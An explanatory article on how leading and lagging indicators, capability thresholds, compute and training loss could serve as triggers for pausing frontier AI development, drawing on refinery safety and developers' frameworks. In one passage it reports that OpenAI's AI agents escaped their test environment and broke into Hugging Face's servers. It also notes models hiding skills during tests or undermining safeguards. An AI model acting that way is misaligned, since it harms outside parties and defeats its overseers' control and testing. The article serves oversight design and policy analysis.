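# Leading and lagging indicators as triggers for pausing frontier AI development

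## What a pause trigger is, and what makes an indicator leading or lagging

A pause trigger is a rule, written in advance, that work on a frontier AI model must stop or be put on hold if a specified observation is made. A company can adopt one for itself, several companies can agree on one, or a government can impose one. The observation may be a warning, such as a test in which the model shows a dangerous skill, or damage already suffered. Safety specialists in other industries call the warnings leading indicators and the records of damage lagging indicators. Much of the argument over pausing AI is about which kind to rely on.

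Frontier models are, roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Alaga and Schuett, gives a more exact definition. A frontier model must come close to or exceed the average ability of the best existing models, and it must also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities. This difference matters because researchers understand new models less well.

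Developers build these models in overlapping stages, and a pause has a different effect at each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data, using thousands of chips over weeks or months. A pause here halts the run or prevents the next one from starting, but the company keeps the partly trained model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often as an agent that runs code and uses tools, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A pause here stops training from changing the model's skills and also ends the agents' activity, which can itself be the danger. In internal use, staff use the model for work such as writing software or researching the next model, and a pause removes their access or the model's tools. The last stage is release. A developer can hold back a release or cut off customers who use the model through its servers, but it cannot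 recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model itself) for download.

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer that pauses work on one model also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and withholds related research papers, so that nobody else reaches the same capability soon after. Other developers do the same once notified. Alaga and Schuett leave open how alike two models must be to count as similar.

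### The parts of a trigger

Suppose that each month an outside tester gives a company's model a hundred well-defended computer systems to break into. If the model gets into more than ten, and the tester and the company's head of safety agree that the result is sound, the company stops all further training of that model within two days. It resumes only when the tester has confirmed that new safeguards work. This rule has an indicator (the number of break-ins), a threshold (ten), judges, an action and a condition for resuming. If the rule didn't name judges, the company could argue about the result for months. It could also restart training a day after stopping if the rule set no condition for resuming.

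The hard part is setting the threshold. Alaga and Schuett want it very high, because a pause is intrusive and should be rare, but they also want it to catch every model that really is dangerous. They give no number. In an expert survey they cite, 93% of 51 respondents thought labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though the vagueness of that phrase probably contributed to the agreement. Who judges whether a model has crossed the threshold also matters, because developers have an incentive to ship quickly and tests take time. The developer can write and run the tests itself, an outside body can write them for the developer to run, or an auditor can do both.

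Under the same scheme, during the pause the developer isolates the model, tries to find out why it failed and makes it safer, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Fine-tuning is one of the activities the scheme halts, so any workable trigger needs an exception for repairs.

A pause trigger differs from an ordinary decision to stop because the rule is written down first. Without a rule set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc, and it gets harder to weigh benefits against risks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A trigger also differs from a general moratorium, which stops everybody regardless of test results, and from a gate, which stops work by default until someone accepts evidence of safety.

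The best-known pattern for pause rules is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. Karnofsky calls X the tripwire. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

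If merely possessing the model breaks the commitment, a developer that waits until a model reaches the tripwire before pausing will already have broken it. Karnofsky concludes that the commitment likely means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near. The scheme therefore needs two thresholds. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt, and the alert threshold is set below it to leave time to respond. People who disagree about whether such models are imminent can still sign up, since the scheme binds them only if the capability appears, and Karnofsky counts this among its attractions.

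### From business cycles to refineries

The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from economics. In the mid-twentieth century, economists at the US National Bureau of Economic Research sorted statistical series by when they turned relative to the business cycle. Building permits lead because they tend to fall before a recession begins. The average length of unemployment lags because it tends to keep rising after a recovery starts. A lagging series is no worse than a leading one, since it confirms what leading series only suggest. Economists classify every series against the same event, the turn in overall economic activity. Safety engineers later borrowed the terms but were less careful to state which event an indicator leads or lags.

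The terms "leading" and "lagging" gained much of their current importance in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, after one accident. Understanding that accident requires a distinction between personal safety and process safety, which the sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009). Personal safety covers hazards such as falls, crushed fingers and vehicle accidents, while process safety covers escapes of toxic or flammable material from the plant and the fires and explosions that may follow. Most injuries come from personal safety hazards, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company manages those.

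On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours while none came out, and faulty alarms and instruments failed to warn them. The 170-foot tower overfilled, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

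BP had been watching the site's recordable injury rate, which was a third of the industry average, Hopkins notes, and improved so much in 2004 that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. Three people had died at the site that year, but the official rate leaves out deaths. A BP vice president told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't because injury rates were improving. Meanwhile, losses of containment, which are leaks and spills of material that should stay inside the pipes, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the level gauge in more than three quarters of startups, and operators did not report it. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same vent system, and BP investigated two of them as safety incidents. The site's safety plan, dated eight days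 before the explosion, included a warning that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

The CSB recommended an independent review, and BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James A. Baker III. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of good process safety. It also faulted BP for relying on lagging, after-the-fact indicators, which made the company more likely to see the need for improvement only once something had gone wrong. The panel counted leaks as a lagging indicator and overdue equipment inspections as a leading one, and recommended that BP track an integrated set of both.

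The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union to jointly develop an industry standard, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. The result, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts the more serious losses of containment and Tier 2 the lesser ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open, and Tier 4 covers operating discipline and the performance of the management system. Keim, presenting for API, drew the tiers as a pyramid with lagging indicators at the top and leading ones at the base. The fourth edition, which API (2026) announced in August, still uses both kinds.

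The standard gives common definitions for Tiers 1 and 2, which API considers suitable for public reporting, but each company defines Tiers 3 and 4 for its own internal use. This matters for designing AI rules because outsiders can compare two companies on what has leaked but have much less information about what might leak next.

### Whether the distinction holds up

Hopkins thinks the Baker panel misdescribed BP's mistake. The injury count at Texas City was a lagging indicator, but the problem was that it measured the wrong hazard. The panel also labelled the leak count as lagging, and that count was plainly getting worse. Even the main new measure the panel proposed was lagging, since it combined fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, which are all recorded after the fact.

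Figures in the panel's tables also support his argument, though he does not use them. Overdue inspections at Texas City, the leading indicator, fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, while leaks rose by half. The inspection figures leave out some kinds of equipment in some years, but a manager who relied on the leading indicator alone would have thought safety was improving.

Hopkins finds three types of indicator in a 2006 guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive. For safety-critical alarms, they are the share of alarm tests done on schedule (type A), the share of alarms that fail when tested (type B), and the number that fail in actual use (type C). Type C is lagging under all the guide's definitions. Type B is leading under the formal definition, because a routine check finds the fault before an accident reveals it, but lagging where the guide separates inputs from outcomes,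 because the alarm was already broken. The formal definition does not cover type A.

The three types apply fairly well to AI. Type A would be the share of planned danger tests that a developer ran on time. Type B would be the share of attempts by hired testers that got past the model's safeguards, and type C the number of times real users got past them. Here too, it is unclear whether the hired testers' successes count as a leading or lagging indicator.

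Hopkins advises counting the failures closest to the harm that happen often enough to form a rate, regardless of whether they are labelled leading or lagging. By his figure, Chinese coal mines were killing well over 10,000 miners a year. He argues that more safety audits would have been welcome, but that nobody should have said safety had improved if the death rate had stayed the same. Failure counts are also harder to manipulate honestly. A manager can shorten a training course to put more people through it without lying, but hiding equipment failures takes some dishonesty.

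This is persuasive for running a refinery. Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year, so its managers could have tracked the rate and reduced it while the plant kept operating. But a pause trigger has to stop work based on what may be a single observation, before a harm that may happen only once, so it matters a great deal whether the indicator comes before the harm. Hopkins acknowledges that an odd event can be useless as a statistic and still be a warning that managers must act on, like the unusual cold-temperature incident at the Longford gas plant in Australia before it exploded.

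### The chain from compute to catastrophe

Specifying the harm clears up most of the confusion about whether an indicator is leading or lagging. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the harm occurs and that people use to predict it. A lagging indicator is a record that the harm, or a failure of the same kind, has already happened. For frontier AI, the candidate indicators form a rough chain.

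| Link | What someone observes | What must still happen before the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A training run uses a certain amount of calculation | The calculation produces a better model |
| Training loss | The model's error in predicting its training data falls | The lower error turns into a dangerous skill |
| Capability | The model shows that skill in a test | Somebody, or the model itself, tries to use it |
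| Safeguard failure | Refusals, monitoring or isolation do not hold | The failure reaches something that matters |
| Near miss | Little or no harm follows, though much could have under slightly different conditions | The conditions are less lucky |
| Incident | People lose data, money or health | A similar failure happens on a far larger scale |
| Catastrophe | Mass deaths, or damage that nobody can repair | |

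Each entry in the right-hand column is a place where the prediction can go wrong. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that compute has tracked capability so far, but that a large model may turn out to be harmless and better algorithms can make a small one dangerous. Indicators further down the table leave fewer places for error, so the evidence is harder to dispute, but less time usually remains to act. The chain is a simplification, since a model might go straight from a skill that nobody tested for to a catastrophe, with no near miss on record.

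If catastrophe is the stated harm, then compute, training loss and capability are leading indicators in the plain sense, since nothing has failed yet. Signals from safeguard failure onward are usually called lagging, because something has already gone wrong. People disagree about near misses. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a paper for process engineers, objects to treating them as lucky warnings, because a barrier has already failed and that failure is itself an unwanted outcome. The paper is right about the barrier, but the same event can still help predict an explosion.

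The same record can be a lagging indicator of one harm and a leading indicator of another. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its AI agents had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. If the stated harm is a break-in by an AI system at an outside company, the record of that incident is lagging because the harm has already occurred. The record is leading if the stated harm is an AI attack that shuts down a national power grid, since it comes before the attack and makes it easier to foresee. A pause that starts the next day is too late for Hugging Face but might still be in time to protect the grid. Treating a grid attack as a bigger break-in, and so calling the record lagging in both cases, would not change how much time is left before the grid attack.

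### Lead time and response time

That remaining time is what a trigger lives or dies by. The lead time, L, is the time between a trigger firing and the harm it is meant to prevent. The response time, R, is the time a developer needs to detect the signal, decide on it and carry out the pause. A trigger fires at the moment its indicator crosses the threshold, whether or not anybody has noticed, so slow detection counts against the developer. A useful trigger needs

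L > R, where R = detection + decision + execution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests its model every six weeks, takes two weeks to agree on what a result means and needs one more to shut the work down. In the worst case, the model crosses the threshold just after a test, and R is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 weeks. If the model crosses the threshold eight weeks before the harm, the indicator is leading, but the company stops work a week after the harm. In practice L is uncertain. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 16 weeks, the company responds in time with a probability of (16 − 9)/12, or about 58%. Testing every two weeks, with the same indicator and threshold, cuts R to 5 weeks and raises the probability to (16 − 5)/12, or about 92%.

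Setting the threshold lower lengthens L instead, which is the purpose of an alert threshold. It also causes more false alarms, meaning pauses when continuing would have been safe.

It also matters whether the pause by itself removes the danger. Danger from what agents do during training ends when the run ends, but the risk that someone steals the weights remains until better security is ready. So for Karnofsky's storage condition, R has to include the time to build the safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum warns that measures against weapons and cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time.

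A lagging indicator has a lead time of zero or less for the harm it records. It can give enough time to respond only to a later harm, though that lead time may be long. Texas City's leak count for 2003 was 493, nearly a quarter higher than the year before, and the explosion came almost fifteen months after the end of 2003. Few response times are longer than that. But BP tracked the count without managing it, as the CSB put it, and the Baker panel found that the company had left it out of its performance contracts, so no manager's pay depended on dealing with the leaks.

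## Capability thresholds as triggers

Most of the pause rules that AI developers have published are triggered when a model shows a dangerous skill in a test, the third link in the chain from compute to catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most describe dangerous levels of ability and compare test results with them. To write such a rule, a developer has to turn a scenario in which people might die into a test score, which takes several steps that each involve some guesswork.

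### From a threat model to a score

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which of those steps an AI model would make easier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability if the threat model for such a harm is plausible and measurable, if tools from around 2021 could not produce the same result, and if the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three capabilities that qualify are help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

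OpenAI puts a model's ability to hide its skills during tests, or to undermine its safeguards, in a separate research category without thresholds of its own, partly because nobody can yet measure such abilities rigorously. These abilities would also make measurements of other capabilities unreliable.

The developer uses the threat model to work out the minimum capability that would make the harm much more likely, and sets the threshold there. For biological weapons, OpenAI assumes that many would-be attackers lack know-how, so a model reaches its lower threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat.

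OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and has experts write tests for each, including some on fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. An attacker might strip out the model's refusals, so the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the same model.

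For each automated test, OpenAI sets a score in advance, which it calls an indicative threshold. A model that exceeds it may have reached the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, then reviews all the evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the panel's recommendation. Exceeding the score therefore leads to a review, which may or may not end in a pause. That is sensible given how often capability tests err.

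### Tripwires and limit evals

Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. He suggests that a good tripwire capability should pose a plausible threat that cheap safeguards can't deal with, since otherwise nobody would need a commitment. The potential damage should be very large, which he takes to mean a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be concrete enough for someone to design a test from it.

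Two of his six candidates concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on making and releasing one, and helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging ones. Two more concern cyberattacks. The last two are making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective and automating or greatly speeding up AI research.

Developers list different capabilities, and a capability missing from a developer's list cannot set off that developer's trigger. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, so a model that OpenAI would have to stop training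 because of its hacking skills could stay below every threshold in Anthropic's policy.

Karnofsky also proposes limit evals. A limit eval is the hardest test of a capability that anyone could actually run and base a decision on. For the first biological tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task as difficult as producing a weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, but a pass would be hard to dismiss. Developers could then design cheaper tests, chosen so that a model that fails one would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

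Failing the quick tests is therefore good evidence that a model is safe in this respect, but passing them doesn't show that it is dangerous, because many models might answer written questions about laboratory work and still be unable to guide an amateur through it. Once models start passing, the developer has to either run the limit eval or act as though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took the second course in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having concluded only that it could not rule out the capability.

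### Pairing danger with protection

A tripwire marks the point at which a developer needs strong safeguards but doesn't specify how strong. Campos and colleagues (2025) address this with two linked measurements, in a framework that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator is one for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) use this scheme as their benchmark in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They add that a developer that cannot reach the required level of control should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can.

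The matching level follows from how much risk the developer is prepared to accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that N people a year seriously try to use the model to make a biological weapon. The risk indicator, p, is the share of volunteers with basic training who complete a harmless stand-in task with the help of an unguarded model. The control indicator, q, is the share of hired testers' attempts that get past the safeguards. If T is the largest number of successful attackers per year that the developer will accept, then

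N × p × q ≤ T, so q ≤ T / (N × p).

If there are 20 serious attempts a year, 10% of volunteers complete the task (the risk indicator), and the tolerance is one success per century (T = 0.01), the safeguards may let through at most 0.01 / (20 × 0.1), or 0.5%, of attempts. That is one in 200. If the next model raises the volunteers' success rate to 40%, the limit falls to 0.125%, or one in 800. A company whose best safeguards let through 1% of attempts would have to stop in both cases.

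Checking the limit also takes time, which should be counted in the response time. To be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, testers would need around 600 independent attempts with no successes. For 0.125%, they would need about 2,400.

N is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows how many people would try, and more might try if they heard that the model was good at it. The calculation also treats success at the harmless task as success with a real weapon. But it requires a developer to state T, which developers have been slow to do. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Without T, a developer can't work out which safeguards are good enough, and so can't tell when a pause should begin or end.

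### What happens when a model reaches a level

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems from start to finish. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

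Training continues when a model reaches High, but OpenAI must protect the weights and cannot release the model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards and security controls, it must "halt further development".

This is the plainest stop rule in the three frameworks, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard, which it writes itself. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected at the time that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 models were approaching or reaching those levels and OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A Critical finding also doesn't rule out a release.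 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model, with strengthened protections and published its *Safety overview* (2026) alongside it.

OpenAI defines its Critical level for self-improvement with what it calls a leading indicator and a lagging indicator, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace when the lagging indicator was met. The lagging indicator is therefore a backstop in case tests for the leading one fail to detect such an agent.

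Anthropic has moved furthest from an automatic pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment when it has a clear lead, or when all competitors at the same level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. Anthropic does not promise a delay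 when a model reaches one of the weapons thresholds, but it does promise safeguards, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, the company cannot release it until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Training can continue before deployment safeguards are in place, but only if the model's weights are secured at a recommended level or another level the company considers adequate.

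| Level reached | Further training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Continues with stronger security | Large-scale use of a High cyber model needs safeguards against the model itself | Waits for safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halts until OpenAI specifies a standard, then needs safeguards | Needs safeguards | Waits for safeguards |
| Anthropic, weapons thresholds | No promised delay | No promised delay | Anthropic plans safeguards but promises no delay |
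| Anthropic, automated research | Waits only if Anthropic leads or has yet to match careful rivals | Same | Same |
| Google DeepMind, alert | Continues during the assessment | Depends on the response plan | Depends on the response plan |
| Google DeepMind, critical | Continues if security is adequate | High-risk use waits for safeguards if the level concerns AI research | Waits for safeguards |

Under all three frameworks, competitors' actions can change the outcome. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one, whereas it had earlier ruled out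 releasing anything above medium risk. Google DeepMind also considers the capabilities of other public models.

Anthropic gives the fullest argument for such clauses, which is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information about the race needed to tell whether its two situations apply, and that the dilemma had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. The reasoning can also be circular, because two companies can each cite the other's release as a reason to relax. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

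A rule that every developer had to follow would remove most of this problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a gate, under which any progress beyond successive capability thresholds would require proof of sufficient safeguards. OpenAI has adopted something similar for itself. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers.

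### How firm the halt conditions are

In an assessment published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth cannot fully explain the low scores.

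They object mainly to the wording on pausing. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like halting development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. An outsider therefore cannot predict whether a given test result would lead to a pause, or establish afterwards that a company broke its word. Some commitments had also weakened between versions without a clear justification.

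The scores measure only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since revised their frameworks, so the scores may not fit the current texts. But the complaint about discretion still applies to Google DeepMind, whose response plan may consist of moving the alert threshold if the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level. This will sometimes be right, because the threshold was set too low. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

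Legal pressure could lead companies to keep their commitments or to weaken them. Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is little compared with the cost of idling a frontier training run, and the threat of fines gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is hard to violate.

Magic, a small developer of coding models, made its rule much more exact. Its 2024 policy set the trigger at a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. Once a model scored higher, Magic had to have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities in place before substantial further development. Nobody needs to interpret "severe" to apply such a rule. But the score isn't directly linked to a threat, since solving programming exercises harms nobody and a model could learn something dangerous without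 getting any better at them. The company can use the score to decide when to start looking for danger, but it still needs the later tests to decide whether the danger is real.

### How far below the threshold the alert must sit

The right gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold depends on how fast models improve, and the best-known measure of that is METR's 50% time horizon. METR tests a model on many tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

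In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. It later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80% version of the horizon.

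Suppose that dangerous ability doubles every d months, that a developer tests every t months and that safeguards take s months to build. If the decision itself takes no time, the worst-case response time is t + s, and ability keeps growing throughout. To be ready when a model reaches the capability threshold, the developer needs

alert level = threshold / 2^((t + s)/d).

If tests run every three months and safeguards take six months, the delay is nine months. With a four-month doubling time, capability grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, during that delay, so the alert must be set at about 1/4.8 of the threshold. The table also shows the alert level for an illustrative threshold of a 40-hour horizon.

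| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Alert level | Alert for a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.4 times | 1/8.4 | 4.7 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8 times | 1/4.8 | 8.4 hours |
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 1/2.4 | 16.4 hours |

A developer that assumed the seven-month trend when the four-month one was correct would set the alert at 16.4 hours. Going from there to 40 hours takes a little over five months at the faster pace, so the safeguards would arrive almost four months late. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it could not have measured the 40-hour threshold. It could have measured the 8.4-hour alert, but that alert would already have fired, because METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more.

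If the developer shortens the delay, it can set the alert level higher and so pause less often without cause. If the safeguards were ready in advance, the delay would be only the three months between tests, and an alert at 1/1.7 of the threshold would be enough. OpenAI says it will begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Google DeepMind designs its alerts to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These alerts cover the gap between tests but leave no time to build safeguards unless the company adds a further margin.

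Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. At the same time, it let six months of improvements after initial training accumulate before the next full assessment, up from three, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time for thorough tests. Both reasons are fair, but in the example above, testing every six months instead of every three lengthens the delay to a year, and the alert has to drop from 1/4.8 of the threshold to 1/8.

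The calculation assumes that danger scales with whatever the developer measures, and that this measure keeps doubling at a steady rate. A time horizon for software tasks may be a poor guide to danger in biology. Even within one field, danger can rise much faster than a test score. If an attack has five stages and the model gets each right half the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 90% per stage, it succeeds 59% of the time, about nineteen times as often, although the score on each stage has less than doubled.

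If the threshold is 59% for the whole attack, an alert at 1/4.8 of that corresponds to about 12%, or 66% per stage. One new model could raise the per-stage figure from 66% to 90%, and the nine months would then shrink to the time the developer takes to train that model.

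## Earlier signals: compute, training loss, research automation and forecasts

A developer that wants more warning than the length of one training run needs signals it can observe before the run ends. It could measure the computation used in the run, track the model's error in predicting text, estimate how much AI research is already automated, or ask forecasters. These signals come earlier in the causal chain leading to catastrophe than capability test results do, so they give more warning but are easier to misread.

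### Compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, engineers estimate it as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits the text into. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer chooses the parameter and token counts before training, so it knows the total in advance. An auditor can check the total the developer reports against the number of chips and the days they ran.

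Training compute is easier to check than most other facts about an unfinished model, so legislators have used it to set legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Crossing these thresholds triggers legal duties but does not stop a training run. In Europe, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The state laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

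A legislature could use the same count to trigger a pause, and the trigger would come well before the end of training. Suppose a cluster of chips performs 10^20 operations a second. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 116 days. It would pass the European threshold after 28 hours and the state threshold on day 12, leaving more than three months before pretraining ends. The response could also be quick, because nobody would have to run a test or argue about how to interpret the result.

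The trouble is that the link between compute and danger weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. After t years, a developer needs

10^26 / 3^t FLOP.

After about two years and one month, the computation needed to train a model with the same ability falls to 10^25 operations, which no longer crosses even the European threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a shortcut called distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect a US slowdown to leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil from. A count of training computation also leaves out the computation a finished model uses to reason through a problem, which can add a great deal to its ability.

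A fixed compute threshold can also cause false alarms, because the largest training runs keep growing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, reproduces a complaint about sample legislation that the company had circulated in Congress. The draft defined frontier models as those trained on 10^25 FLOP, while the frontier was at about 10^27, so a company could fall under the law with 1% of the leaders' compute. The arithmetic is right, but if efficiency improves as fast as in the example above, a model trained on 10^25 FLOP can do what one trained on 10^26 FLOP did two years earlier, which may or may not be harmless. Regulators can therefore use compute to decide whose models to examine, roughly as existing laws do, but compute alone is a poor reason to stop a developer.

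### Training loss

Training loss comes one link closer to capability. When a language model processes a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Log-perplexity is another name for cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The product is 0.1, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.2. On average the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Developers measure this on held-out text, which the model has not trained on, since otherwise it could score well by memorising.

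On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence" that the whole industry track this number and agree on limits based on it. He also published OpenAI's own figures, which were measured on held-out parts of the company's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he associates with each level. The right-hand column below converts his figures, assuming they use natural logarithms, into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

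| What OpenAI observed or expects | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 makes productive use of step-by-step reasoning | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Transformative abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.80 | above 45% |
| A model begins to resolve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
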